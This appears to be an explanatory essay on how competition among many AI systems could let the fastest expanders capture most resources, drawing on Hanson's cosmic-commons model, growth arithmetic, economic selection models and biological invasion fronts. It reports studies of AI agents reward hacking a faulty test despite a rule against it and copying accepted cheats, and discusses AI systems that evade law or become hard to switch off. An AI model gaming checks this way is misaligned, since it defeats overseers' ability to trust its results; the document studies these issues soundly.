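# Competition Among Many AI Systems and the Race to Take Resources

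## The argument and the terms it uses

Writers on the long-term future have considered how AI systems might compete for resources in a world where many of them act independently, none can hold the others back, and a great deal of energy and matter is unclaimed, most of it in space. The worry is that the systems that take resources fastest will end up with nearly all of them, even if most of the others want only a modest amount and would gladly share. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), gave the idea its best-known form. Its colonists could be creatures or machines of any sort, but the paper does not discuss AI. Later writers applied the idea to AI, largely because a mind that runs on a computer can copy itself, so a population of such minds could grow and change far faster than a human one.

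Saying that an AI system "wants" something means only that it reliably acts to bring that thing about. The argument does not depend on whether the system has feelings about it.

### Basic terms

A *commons* is a stock of resources that nobody owns and that go to whoever takes them first. Fish in the open ocean are the usual example. A fish belongs to the boat that catches it, and if one boat leaves a fish for next year, another may catch it first. Asteroids and distant stars would also be a commons if nobody could enforce a claim to them.

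A *multipolar world* is one in which many independent actors hold power and none can dictate to the rest. Today's great powers live in roughly such a world. The opposite is a *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. This matters for a race into space, because a government that controls only one planet cannot stop it.

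Goals differ in how many resources are useful for achieving them. A system built to keep one city's lights on has a *satiable goal*, because a limited amount of power is enough to achieve it fully or almost fully. A system built to compute as many digits of pi as possible has an *open-ended goal*, because it can always use more matter and energy to compute more digits.

A *selection effect* occurs when a behaviour becomes more common because the actors that show it grow or survive more than others, without any actor changing its mind. For example, an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria on a hospital ward but spares a few resistant ones. A month later, nearly all the bacteria there are resistant because the survivors have multiplied, without any of them having learned to resist the drug.

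### The argument in five premises

Hanson stated his assumptions for colonists spreading from star to star. Their values are diverse, or at least changeable, and each colony has enough autonomy to act on its own. Waves of colonisation start far enough apart for selection to run its course before they meet. Nobody enforces property rights in stars that no one has reached, so the first to land keeps the prize. The same reasoning in a more general form covers AI systems within one solar system as well:

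1. Many independent actors exist, and they differ in what they want and how they pursue it.
2. Large resources lie unclaimed, and go to whoever takes them first.
3. Some actors expand faster than others.
4. Expansion pays for more expansion: a captured asteroid supplies the metal and energy for reaching the next one.
5. Nothing effectively restrains the fastest expanders.

Conclusion: the fastest expanders come to hold most of the resources, whatever most of the actors wanted.

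The last clause of the conclusion is surprising, but a simple example makes it easier to see. Suppose a hundred AI systems share a belt of a million asteroids. Ninety-nine of them stop after taking ten asteroids each, while the hundredth has an open-ended goal. The ninety-nine take 990 asteroids in total, and the hundredth takes the remaining 999,010, about 99.9 per cent of the belt. It need not be especially quick or clever to do so, because the others have stopped expanding. Almost the whole belt is taken even though ninety-nine of the hundred systems favoured leaving most of it alone.

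The argument rests largely on the fourth premise, that each asteroid can be used to build more mining systems, because this makes an early lead grow on its own. If all the machinery had to come from Earth, a system that worked twice as fast would collect twice as many asteroids, and the ratio would stay at two to one.

The first and fifth premises are easy to confuse, but someone could accept one and reject the other. Countries, for example, are many and independent, yet they have sometimes restrained one another by treaty. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi names three conditions that could relieve competitive pressure (a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders). If any of them did so, the fifth premise would be false.

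Assadi calls this kind of outcome an *evolutionary future*, meaning one in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The result may or may not be bad. The definition excludes much ordinary competition, because people chose it for a purpose. Societies set up markets so that firms will compete for customers and hold elections so that politicians will compete for votes, but nobody set up the race for the asteroids in the toy case.

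### Two routes to the same conclusion

Writers on the subject often run together two quite different processes, both of which fit the five premises.

One is a *race by incentive*. Suppose two systems face a region that holds 100 units of energy, and both want the energy for some further purpose. If both expand at an easy pace, they get 50 units each. Hurrying uses energy, so if both hurry, they burn 40 units between them and finish with 30 each. If only one hurries, it finishes with 70 and the other with 10. Whatever the other does, each system gets more by hurrying (70 instead of 50, or 30 instead of 10). So both hurry and finish with 30, though both would prefer that neither hurried and each got 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

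The other is a *selection of values*, in which no actor faces a dilemma or does anything it regrets. Some actors spend part of what they take on things they care about, such as art or digits of pi, and a few spend everything on taking more. The first group may carry on contentedly for as long as it likes, but its share of the whole shrinks with every round of expansion. The extreme case is the *pure expander*, an actor that values only growth and taking resources, and may therefore have an edge that actors with other aims cannot copy. Hanson's own derivation is mainly of this kind. The colonists who remain at the *frontier*, the outermost zone where unclaimed resources are being taken, are those who put staying there first, because the others have fallen behind.

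Assadi described the same process more informally in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. Ships leave Earth in all directions, each trying to claim as much space as it can. Nothing travels faster than light, so latecomers cannot easily catch up, and whoever passes through a region first may gain a lasting advantage there. If those who only want to copy themselves travel a little faster than the others, they make up a growing fraction of the wave of ships as it moves outward.

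The spread of farming shows why incentives and selection are so easy to confuse. According to Assadi, early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the hunter-gatherers around them. But an acre of farmland fed more people than an acre of forest, so farming peoples grew more numerous and tended to win conflicts over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming themselves. Those who took up farming to keep their land were responding to an incentive, while farming spread by selection where farmers' descendants filled land that hunter-gatherers had lost. Both processes happened at once, and either one leads to a world of farmers.

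Assadi argues that changing values would still matter after competition ended. Someone might then be able to choose the future deliberately, but if competition had already reshaped what the surviving actors want, those choosing might see nothing wrong. A race by incentive, by contrast, leaves its participants poorer but doesn't change their original aims.

The difference affects which remedies would work. In a race by incentive, each participant has a reason to accept an enforceable agreement to slow down, because it makes all of them better off. A pure expander only loses by such an agreement, so the other actors would need measures that don't depend on its consent, such as preventing anyone from creating pure expanders or keeping them too weak to matter.

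Bostrom had already more or less separated the race from evolutionary selection in 2005. His list of problems that a singleton might solve has one entry for a space colonisation race and another for undesirable evolutionary pathways. He cites Hanson's model only under the race, which is slightly odd because Hanson's argument depends on selection.

### How the idea developed

Selection arguments about spacefaring civilisations are older than 1998, and the early ones reached the opposite conclusion, that selection favours restraint. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that the distances between stars limit every civilisation's growth, and that only those that replace material growth with non-material goals survive the resulting crisis. A year earlier, Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they invent powerful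 enough weapons, so the ones that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least inclined to conquer it.

In a note on the first page of his paper, Hanson credits Carl Feynman with suggesting that a selection effect might determine how colonists at a distant frontier behave. Hanson was writing about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which he thought relied too much on astronomers' intuitions about how societies work, and he wanted to use economic theory instead. One of his aims was to explain why the sky looks so empty. He proposed that a wave of colonists might have passed through long ago like a wildfire, "turning most easy kindling into a residue of charcoal and ash" and leaving behind whatever burned too slowly to be worth the delay. He added that the same analysis might also describe humanity's own descendants. He left property rights and other forms of coordination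 among the colonies to future work.

Bostrom extended the idea from stars to minds in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which asked whether unguided evolution among advanced beings might eliminate what makes their lives worth living. A year later, he wrote that there is no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures always push in a good direction, and that a singleton could deliberately change which traits those pressures favor. *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an extreme version, retold by Assadi, in which digital minds in economic competition might lose conscious experience altogether if it did not help them do their jobs.

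In the same year, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", an essay with examples ranging from arms races to cut-throat industries. In each, competitors give up something they value to gain an edge over their rivals, until everyone has given it up and nobody has the edge. The essay is mostly about incentives, though some of its examples, such as a population of rats that grows until its island can support no more, are cases of selection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished incentives from selection in a public talk in July 2025. He was fairly hopeful that coordination could deal with many races driven by incentives, and regarded actors that value only expansion as the harder problem.

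### Displacement without attack

None of the five premises involves violence. People could be displaced in such a world without any AI system attacking them or wishing them harm.

The mildest way people could lose out is for their share of resources to shrink. They might keep every field and power station they have now while the AI systems around them grow a thousandfold. Nobody would have taken anything from them, but they would have little say in decisions that depend on who controls the most energy or machinery.

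Rising prices are a second way people could lose access to resources. When richer people move to a city and rents go up, a tenant may have to leave, even though every sale and lease was voluntary. People might be in the same position if they had to compete for electricity or land with AI systems that put all their income back into expansion. Legal ownership would protect those who already had enough to live on, as long as the law was enforced, but everyone else would depend on what they could still afford to buy.

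The third way is through the commons, which includes much of what keeps people alive. A family might draw its water from a shallow well. If the neighbours drill deeper wells to irrigate their crops, the water table could sink and the family's well run dry, even though the neighbours never set foot on the family's land and may not know the well exists. Sunlight has no owner either. An AI system that put enough solar collectors between the Sun and the Earth, for purposes unrelated to people, would block the light their crops need.

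## How faster growers come to hold most of the resources

In the example of the hundred asteroid miners, one miner easily ended up with nearly everything because the other ninety-nine stopped. The same result follows even if nobody stops, as long as some actors keep growing faster than others. A few lines of algebra show how long this takes.

### The growth gap

Suppose that two groups of AI systems use what they hold to get more. Group A's holdings grow at a continuous rate *a*, and group B's at a slower rate *b*. (Growth is continuous when each new unit starts producing at once, so a group growing at 30 per cent ends the year about 35 per cent larger.) If the groups start with A₀ and B₀, then after *t* years they hold

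A = A₀ e^(at) and B = B₀ e^(bt)

where e is about 2.718. Dividing the first by the second gives

A / B = (A₀ / B₀) e^((a − b)t)

How fast the ratio between the groups' resources changes depends only on the difference between their growth rates, so it is the same whether the groups grow at 30 and 10 per cent or at 22 and 2 per cent.

Suppose A's resources grow continuously at 30 per cent a year and B's at 10 per cent, and A starts with 1 unit out of 100 while B has the other 99. The ratio of A's resources to B's grows by a factor of e^(0.2t) over t years, so A catches up with B when this factor reaches 99, after about 23 years. Another 23 years multiplies the ratio by 99 again, leaving A with 99 per cent of the total.

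| Years | A holds | B holds | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 20 | 269 | 7% |
| 23 | about 985 | about 985 | 50% |
| 46 | about 970,000 | about 9,800 | 99% |

Group B's share has fallen from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, but B is ninety-nine times richer than when it started. Growth of the total has sped up from about 10 per cent a year to almost 30, although neither group's growth rate has changed. Biologists know a general version of this as Fisher's theorem, under which the average growth rate rises faster when the members of a population differ more in how fast they multiply.

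By the same formula, a much smaller starting share would delay A relatively little. If A started with one millionth of the resources instead of one hundredth, it would reach half after 69 years instead of 23, and each further thousandfold reduction would add only about 35 years. Narrowing the gap in growth rates would delay A far more. With a gap of one percentage point instead of twenty, A would need 460 years to get from 1 per cent to half.

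B loses in absolute terms only if the free resources run out or somebody takes what it has. If the total can grow tenfold, from 100 units to 1,000, the two groups hit that limit after about 19 years, when A has just 32 per cent. With room for hundredfold growth, A has 80 per cent at the limit, and it reaches 99 per cent only with room for almost ten-thousandfold growth. A race over a small stock of resources can therefore end before the faster grower holds most of them.

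B's outcome at the limit depends on whether it can keep its holdings. If it can, it stays at about 680 units permanently, nearly seven times what it began with. If A keeps gaining on B at the same pace, by buying B's holdings or taking them by force, B drops below its original 99 units around year 34 and has about 10 left by year 46.

These numbers hold only if the gap lasts. If two groups swapped growth rates every five years, the ratio between them would be the same at the end of each decade as at the start. Assadi thinks the modern world shows so little selection among institutions partly for a similar reason. Technology changes so quickly, on this view, that a practice loses its advantage before it can take over. If technology eventually stagnated, the same practices would stay advantageous long enough to spread everywhere. So rapid progress may delay the outcome in the table, even though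 it also makes large differences in growth more likely.

### What kind of saver ends up with the wealth

An actor's growth rate depends on the return on its investments and how much of that return it reinvests. Economists studied both factors in human savers, starting with patience.

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some households are more patient than others, society will split into a thrifty class that has all it could want and a class living at subsistence. A household's discount rate measures its impatience. A household that discounts at 5 per cent a year values consumption next year about 5 per cent less than the same consumption now. Households save when the interest rate is above their discount rate and run down their wealth when it is below. In the simplest version of the model, wealth grows at the interest rate minus the discount rate, so the ratio of a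 2 per cent discounter's wealth to a 5 per cent discounter's grows by a factor of e^(0.03t) over t years. The same formula described the two groups of AI systems, but here the difference in growth rates comes from a difference in patience. The patient household would go from 1 per cent of their joint wealth to half in about 150 years.

That calculation holds the interest rate fixed, and the economist Hayashi notes that households then divide into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks to nothing or to subsistence. In a whole economy, the patient households' saving adds to the stock of capital, which reduces what each further unit earns. The interest rate falls until it equals the discount rate of the most patient household, and at that rate every other household prefers to spend its capital. Robert Becker proved in 1980 that in the resulting steady state the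 most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

Becker's result is sensitive to its assumptions, which include that households live forever, never change in patience, all earn the same return and cannot borrow against future wages. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* adds a steady arrival of new households that start with nothing and that existing households leave out of their plans. Ramsey's outcome is still possible in this model, but so is one in which less patient households also hold capital. The impatient households in Becker's model stay poor but avoid destitution because they can always sell their labour. An actor whose labour nobody needed would not have that protection.

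Who wins depends on how much risk each competitor takes, as well as on patience. Someone who repeatedly stakes half their wealth on an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning gains 10 per cent a round on average. Yet over many rounds they are almost sure to end up with next to nothing, because a win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so one of each leaves three quarters of the original sum. Staking a fifth gives an average gain of only 4 per cent, but wealth typically grows by about 2 per cent a round, the most that staking any fixed fraction can achieve. Gamblers call choosing the fraction that maximises this typical growth the Kelly rule.

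Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended the idea to markets in 1992. The odds in a market are not fixed, because prices depend on what everyone else is buying. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) summarises their result: if a single trader's rule gives the highest expected growth of wealth share, that trader ends up with all the wealth, and prices settle where they would if nobody else were trading. The winning rule is to save at least as large a fraction as anyone else and to divide the savings among assets according to the true probabilities that they will pay. A rational trader with different tastes for risk can lose everything to traders whose rules produce faster growth, even if those rules make no sense as anyone's considered preferences.

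The likely winner of the race among AI systems is therefore one that reinvests nearly everything, has accurate beliefs and avoids bets that could ruin it, rather than the most reckless system. An actor needs to be cautious mainly about risks that could hit all of its holdings at once. A system with ten thousand mining craft that fail independently loses close to the expected number each year, so it can safely risk any one of them.

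Later work limits the 1992 result in two ways. If traders are equally patient and can insure against every possible outcome, those with correct beliefs survive regardless of their attitudes to risk. If they cannot insure against everything, even correct beliefs may not help them survive. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, over-optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset. Well-informed traders sensibly respond to that price by consuming more and saving less, and the lower saving eventually drives them out of the market.

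Their work on firms is harder to reconcile with the simple growth formula. When firms use their own profits to expand, each firm's profitability depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms own the capital. The process may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. For the two groups, *a* and *b* would change as the shares changed, so A's early lead would not guarantee that it stayed ahead.

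Other models let population change as well as wealth. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models a population that has grown to the largest size its environment can sustain. The people who remain have the preferences that leave the most descendants. They act as if they valued every future generation as much as their own, and they save at the "golden rule" rate, which yields the highest consumption that can continue from generation to generation.

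The economist Collins (2013) points out in *Natural selection and saving* that actual saving in rich Western countries is well below the golden rule, although some Asian countries come closer or may even exceed it. Selection has had thousands of generations to work on human patience, so either it worked too slowly or it favoured something the model leaves out, such as caution about disasters that hit everyone together.

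Shortly before he wrote about the cosmic commons, Hanson (1997) cited both the 1992 and the 1990 papers in *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an internet discussion list, and asked whether people's descendants would still want what people want. He thought that sexual reproduction favours giving each successive generation half the weight of the one before, because a child carries half of a parent's genes. This is much less patient than Hansson and Stuart's result. Copying without sex removes the reason for the discount, so Hanson expected the future to belong to "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians update their beliefs by the laws of probability). An AI system that copies itself in full fits that description fairly well.

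### Selection at the edge of an expanding population

The economic models cover who owns wealth but not where things are located. Biologists have observed selection in populations spreading into empty territory, which is closer to a race into space.

Australia imported cane toads from Hawai'i in 1935 to control insect pests. The toads spread west across the tropics, at first by less than 15 kilometres a year and later by more than 50. Benjamin Phillips and colleagues measured the legs of 552 toads over ten months as the invasion passed their study site. They reported in 2006 that longer-legged toads tended to arrive first, though the correlation was modest (−0.34).

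*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) pooled 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads in French Guiana, Hawai'i and Australia. Across tropical Australia, the average distance a toad covered rose from about 20 metres a day in long-settled areas to about 200 at the invasion front. Toads hardly move around in French Guiana, which is part of their native range, so the difference can't be explained by settled toads having slowed down. Toads bred in captivity inherit their parents' tendency to disperse, so the difference is at least partly genetic.

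Two processes drive the change, according to Shine and colleagues. The first is the growth gap from the arithmetic. The front has few toads and plenty of food, so the fastest breeders multiply fastest. The second is *spatial sorting*, a term from a 2011 paper by Richard Shine, Gregory Brown and Benjamin Phillips. Only the toads that travel farthest reach the leading edge, where they can only mate with others that have travelled as far. Their offspring inherit long-distance habits from both parents, and the next generation starts from there. Spatial sorting would make the front advance faster even if every toad had the same number of young.

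The acceleration did not happen everywhere. Toads stayed sedentary in Hawai'i, where they had no vast stretch of open habitat to cross and porous, patchily dry ground made long journeys dangerous. Australia's southern front, where nights are cold, has moved by less than 10 kilometres a year, and the toads there travel no farther than those in older populations nearby. Strong selection for speed apparently requires a large, continuous and hospitable region as well as inherited variation.

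*Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, by Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues, found that toads from the invasion front had more endurance than toads from an old population but were no quicker. Research Career's news item *Toads ramp up fitness regime for invasion* reports that many of the toads at the front had spinal injuries or arthritis. Traits that do an animal considerable harm can still be selected for at a front, as long as the animal gets there first and breeds. *Living on the Edge*, a review of invasion fronts, describes a related trade-off in which successive generations may become better at colonising but less suited to competing with neighbours. An actor that is very good at reaching empty territory might therefore have trouble holding it when others arrive.

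Researchers cannot rerun an invasion in the field to see what would have happened without evolution, but they can in the laboratory. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, set up 18 invasions by bean beetles. Each began with 50 beetles in a line of 144 small dishes, with seven black-eyed peas in each dish and short tubes between neighbouring dishes. Once a generation, the beetles had two hours to walk along the tubes. In nine invasions, the experimenters then pooled all the beetles and put them back at random, keeping the number of males and females in each dish unchanged, so fast walkers were no more likely than other beetles to breed at the front. In the other nine, the beetles bred wherever they had ended up.

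After ten generations the unshuffled invasions had spread 8.9 per cent farther on average. When Ochocki and Miller raised descendants from both sets under identical conditions, those from the unshuffled fronts dispersed farther but had no more offspring, which confirms that the beetles had evolved to disperse farther. The effect on speed was modest, but the effect on predictability was much larger. The speeds of the unshuffled invasions varied about 41 times as much, and the two slowest of all 18 invasions were unshuffled. One or two beetles often founded the population of a leading dish, so their genes, whether good or bad for dispersal, could dominate the front from then on.

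Other experiments had different results. In plants that reproduce asexually, evolution made repeated invasions more alike, and Ochocki and Miller suggest that without any mixing of genes, the fastest lineage takes over the front. They also cite studies in which good dispersers had fewer offspring. Software that copies itself is more like the plants than the beetles, which would make a race among AI systems easier to predict, at least if many copies travelled at once. If only a few craft founded each new outpost, chance could still determine what the next wave was like.

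### Whether AI systems meet the conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and some kinds multiply faster than others. None of these requires genes, so the conditions might also hold for ideas, firms or software. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three.

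AI systems will vary because companies and armies want different things from them and will adapt them accordingly. Systems can also easily come to resemble one another, because developers build each one on the code, training data and designs of earlier ones, and agents may imitate one another. Their growth differs because people adopt some systems widely and drop others. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also stressed that AI generations could be so short that millions would fit into a human lifetime. That may be true of software, but mines, power stations and rockets take time to build, so physical expansion need not be as fast.

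Hendrycks also made a stronger claim, that selection will favour *selfish* systems. By this he meant systems whose behaviour spreads their own kind, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, while a competitor tells its system only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's system has every option the law-abiding one has, plus some illegal ones, so on average it earns more, and other companies copy it. Likewise, a system that is hard to switch off because people's daily work depends on it is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to replace.

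How worrying the claim is depends partly on how broadly one defines "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people develop smarter systems that are harder for humans to understand. Most people would call that an unfortunate side effect. Selection may well make such side effects common, but this is a much weaker claim than saying it will produce systems that grab resources.

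The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich objected in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development so far resembles dog breeding more than the evolution of wolves. Breeders have mostly chosen docile dogs to have puppies. Buyers and developers likewise decide which AI systems to copy, and even in a ruthless market they may choose obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that systems which escaped human control and reproduced on their own would be dangerous. Hendrycks would presumably reply that competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, including what to build next, until people no longer choose which systems get copied.

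The objection seems right about AI systems whose spread depends on customers. A system that gets more computers only when somebody chooses to rent them for it is under pressure to please that person, or at least to appear to. But the growth formula applies to actors that control what they earn and reinvest it. A mining system that builds more mining systems out of asteroids has no customer to please, and the breeder's only lasting influence is on the goals the system had when it left. Copying with error correction might preserve those goals perfectly, but it would not stop the fastest-growing existing lineage from outgrowing the rest.

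### Copying a rival and outgrowing it

A behaviour can become common through imitation as well as selection. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, make this distinction for markets, where wealth may flow to successful traders or traders may learn from one another. They expect learning to matter more in a slow market, such as housing in a small town, and flows of wealth to matter more in busy financial markets, where people trade faster than they learn.

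Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples of evolution outside biology, show both growth at a rival's expense and imitation. Google's Chrome won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Microsoft then replaced Explorer with a browser based on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a product that Google does not own.

The fastest-growing actor's share of the resources climbs towards the whole if nobody copies its methods. If every slower actor copies them, all of the actors expand at the same rate and their shares stop changing, though the commons may disappear even faster.

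The best recent evidence on AI agents is about imitation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents whose model parameters stayed fixed throughout. Reward hacking means exploiting a grading flaw to get a passing score. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and a rule against writing code to fool the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the faulty test, or stop and report the faulty test.

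In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' previous submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

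Vaid also tracked cheating in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. The proportion of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. In separate runs, warnings from honest agents held the proportion of cheaters to 12 per cent after three rounds.

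In Lewontin's terms, the experiments found plenty of variation. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while most of the OpenAI models copied readily. (Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.)

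The evidence for inheritance is weaker, because a habit that spreads almost instantly through a team can fail to carry over to a new agent or task. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, barely above the baseline. On the second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

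The experiments did not let some agents grow faster than others. An agent whose cheat was accepted got a label in a file, but no extra computing time, money or copies of itself. Every agent could use its tools at most 20 times, whether it cheated or not, and Vaid fixed the number of agents in advance. The experiments show how quickly AI agents can pick up a forbidden method from one another, but they do not test whether agents that take more resources come to outnumber the rest. A test of that would need agents to keep what they earn and spend it on running more copies of themselves, and someone would have to track their shares over many rounds.

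## Hanson's model of an expanding frontier

The colonies in Hanson's model keep the resources they take and use them to make more of their own kind, which the agents in Vaid's experiments could not do. Hanson asked how colonists would behave at the front of a wave of interstellar settlement that had been spreading for so long that only the fastest remained there. The answer depends surprisingly little on who the colonists are or what their ancestors wanted.

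### One generation of colonies

The model treats space as a desert with scattered *oases*, such as stars, that are rich in useful matter and energy. A colonising craft, or *seed*, lands at an oasis and turns local material into mines, generators and factories, which build more of the same. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a chapter that applies the model to humanity's descendants a million years from now, allows for seeds of any size from a pollen grain to a battleship.

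After growing for s years, a colony has resources R to spend on new seeds. Each seed costs C to launch, so the colony can send N = R/C of them. Many will hit dust or break down on the way. Hanson writes A for the number of seeds a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive a trip of length x. If one seed in a hundred survives, A is 100, and A rises with distance. As long as seeds find free oases when they arrive, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

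G = N / A = R / (C·A)

This is the colony's *generational growth*. A generation lasts from one landing to the next, so if seeds fly at speed v, its length is

T = s + x/v

where s includes the time a seed needs to slow down at the end of its flight. Each generation moves a family of colonies forward by x, so its average speed is x/T. The family always advances more slowly than its seeds fly, because it spends years growing between flights.

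Colonists can choose how long to wait, how far and how fast their seeds fly, and how sturdy the seeds are. At a stable leading edge, they choose whatever maximises x/T while keeping G at least 1. A family with G below 1 shrinks every generation, so it eventually dies out however fast it moves.

### Why surplus growth becomes speed

The paper contains no figures for how fast seeds fly or how often they fail, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light (0.5c) and that the fraction surviving a trip of x light-years is e^(−x/10). About 37 per cent then survive a trip of 10 light-years, and one in a thousand survives 69 light-years. Suppose also that a colony can launch 1,000 seeds after 100 years.

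If the seeds fly 50 light-years, about seven survive, so the family grows nearly sevenfold in each 200-year generation and advances at 0.25c. Members that flew 60 light-years instead would still multiply, by about two and a half times per generation, and would advance at 0.273c. Eventually they would be numerous ahead of the old front, and the slower colonists would reach stars that were already colonized.

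The new front would be vulnerable in the same way. Colonies at the edge that more than replace themselves can give up some of that growth to fly farther or leave sooner. The process stops when the leading colonies fly 69 light-years and advance at 0.290c, because then only one of each colony's thousand seeds survives on average, leaving no growth to give up. Colonies that flew 80 light-years would advance faster, at 0.308c, but each would leave only a third of a successor on average. A million such colonies would dwindle to about 18 in ten generations.

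At a stable edge, on average, one seed from each oasis founds a new colony. Hanson compares this to plants: a plant may scatter thousands of seeds, and on average one of them grows into a plant that seeds in turn. The number of colonies grows behind the edge, where less ambitious flights let more seeds survive. A spherical front also has to cover more space as it expands, so its colonists fly somewhat less far and less fast than they would on a flat front.

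Some living populations seem to show a similar tradeoff. *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* found that after eight generations, populations at the edge dispersed more than those in the core but had lower growth rates. This was unexpected, because having more offspring should also help a population colonise new ground. One possible explanation is that moving farther uses energy that would otherwise go into reproduction. The parallel with Hanson's seeds is loose, since it is deaths on long flights that reduce the seeds' growth.

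### When to launch, and how much to spend

The same illustration shows how long a colony should grow before it launches seeds. Suppose a colony has 10 seeds if it waits 50 years, 1,000 if it waits 100 and 5,000 if it waits 200, and that in each case the seeds fly as far as they can while still leaving one survivor on average.

| Years of growth | Seeds | Light-years flown | Years per generation | Speed of the front |
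|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 23 | 96 | 0.240c |
| 100 | 1,000 | 69 | 238 | 0.290c |
| 200 | 5,000 | 85 | 370 | 0.230c |

Waiting 100 years is the best of the three. The second 50 years multiply the number of seeds by 100 and add 46 light-years to their range. The next 100 years multiply the number only by five and add 16 light-years, which is not worth the delay. One more year of growth at rate g adds 10g light-years of range, and for a front moving at 0.290c, this makes up for the lost year only if g is above about 7 per cent. A colony should therefore keep growing until its growth rate falls to about 7 per cent, and then launch.

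Hanson generalizes this result. If the risk per light-year is constant, colonies at the edge launch only once local growth has begun to slow. If growth were steady or speeding up, a colony with good reason to wait this year would have at least as good a reason to wait next year. He infers that colonists who want their descendants to win the race would not leave the Solar System in earnest until economic growth there slowed.

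That would reverse a very long trend. By Hanson's figures, the human population doubled about once every thousand years after farming began, while the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Judging from those transitions, he thought another one within this century might shorten the doubling time to two weeks. Anyone who left during such a boom would risk losing their head start to richer, better-equipped colonists who left later.

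A colony that waits 100 years but keeps half its resources for other purposes launches 500 seeds, which can fly 62 light-years, and its family advances at 0.277c. Keeping back half its resources reduces its speed by less than 5 per cent, because range depends on the logarithm of the number of seeds. But over 1,000 light-years, the family arrives about 160 years later than one that uses all its resources for seeds, and after about 1,500 light-years it is a generation behind. It finds more and more stars occupied, unless it can postpone its other uses of resources until the race is over.

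A small handicap therefore removes a family from the front only if the race is long. A delay of 160 years per thousand light-years adds up to less than a decade over a few dozen light-years, and a lucky landing or an early start could easily outweigh that.

### Hardy seeds and patient colonists

Hardier seeds are very valuable at the frontier. A seed that is twice as hardy has the same chance of surviving a trip twice as long. If the risk per light-year is constant, doubling hardiness reduces the number of seeds needed for one survivor to its square root, from 1,000 to about 32 in the illustration. A colony would therefore gain by switching to the hardier seeds as long as each took less than 32 times the resources of a plain one. If each took ten times the resources, the colony could make only 100 seeds, but the front would still speed up from 0.290c to 0.324c. Hanson calculates that a trillion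 plain seeds are worth a million that are twice as hardy, or a thousand that are twice as hardy again.

Selection also makes colonists patient in an unusual way. Once the wave has settled into a steady shape, the value of a new colony depends only on its distance from the moving front. To these colonists, a colony at the front today is worth the same as one at the front in a million years. They would therefore wait indefinitely for an investment's benefits, as long as those benefits moved forward as fast as the wave. Hanson suggests that this might apply to research, although his model leaves out new technology.

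The same colonists would be impatient about anything that stayed in one place. In the illustration, a seed at the leading edge is worth about 7 per cent less if it lands at a particular star a year later, because the front has moved on. So the colonists might fund a research programme lasting ten thousand years but refuse to spend fifty years developing a planet. A single discount rate, like the one each of Ramsey's households has, cannot describe both choices.

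### Falling behind

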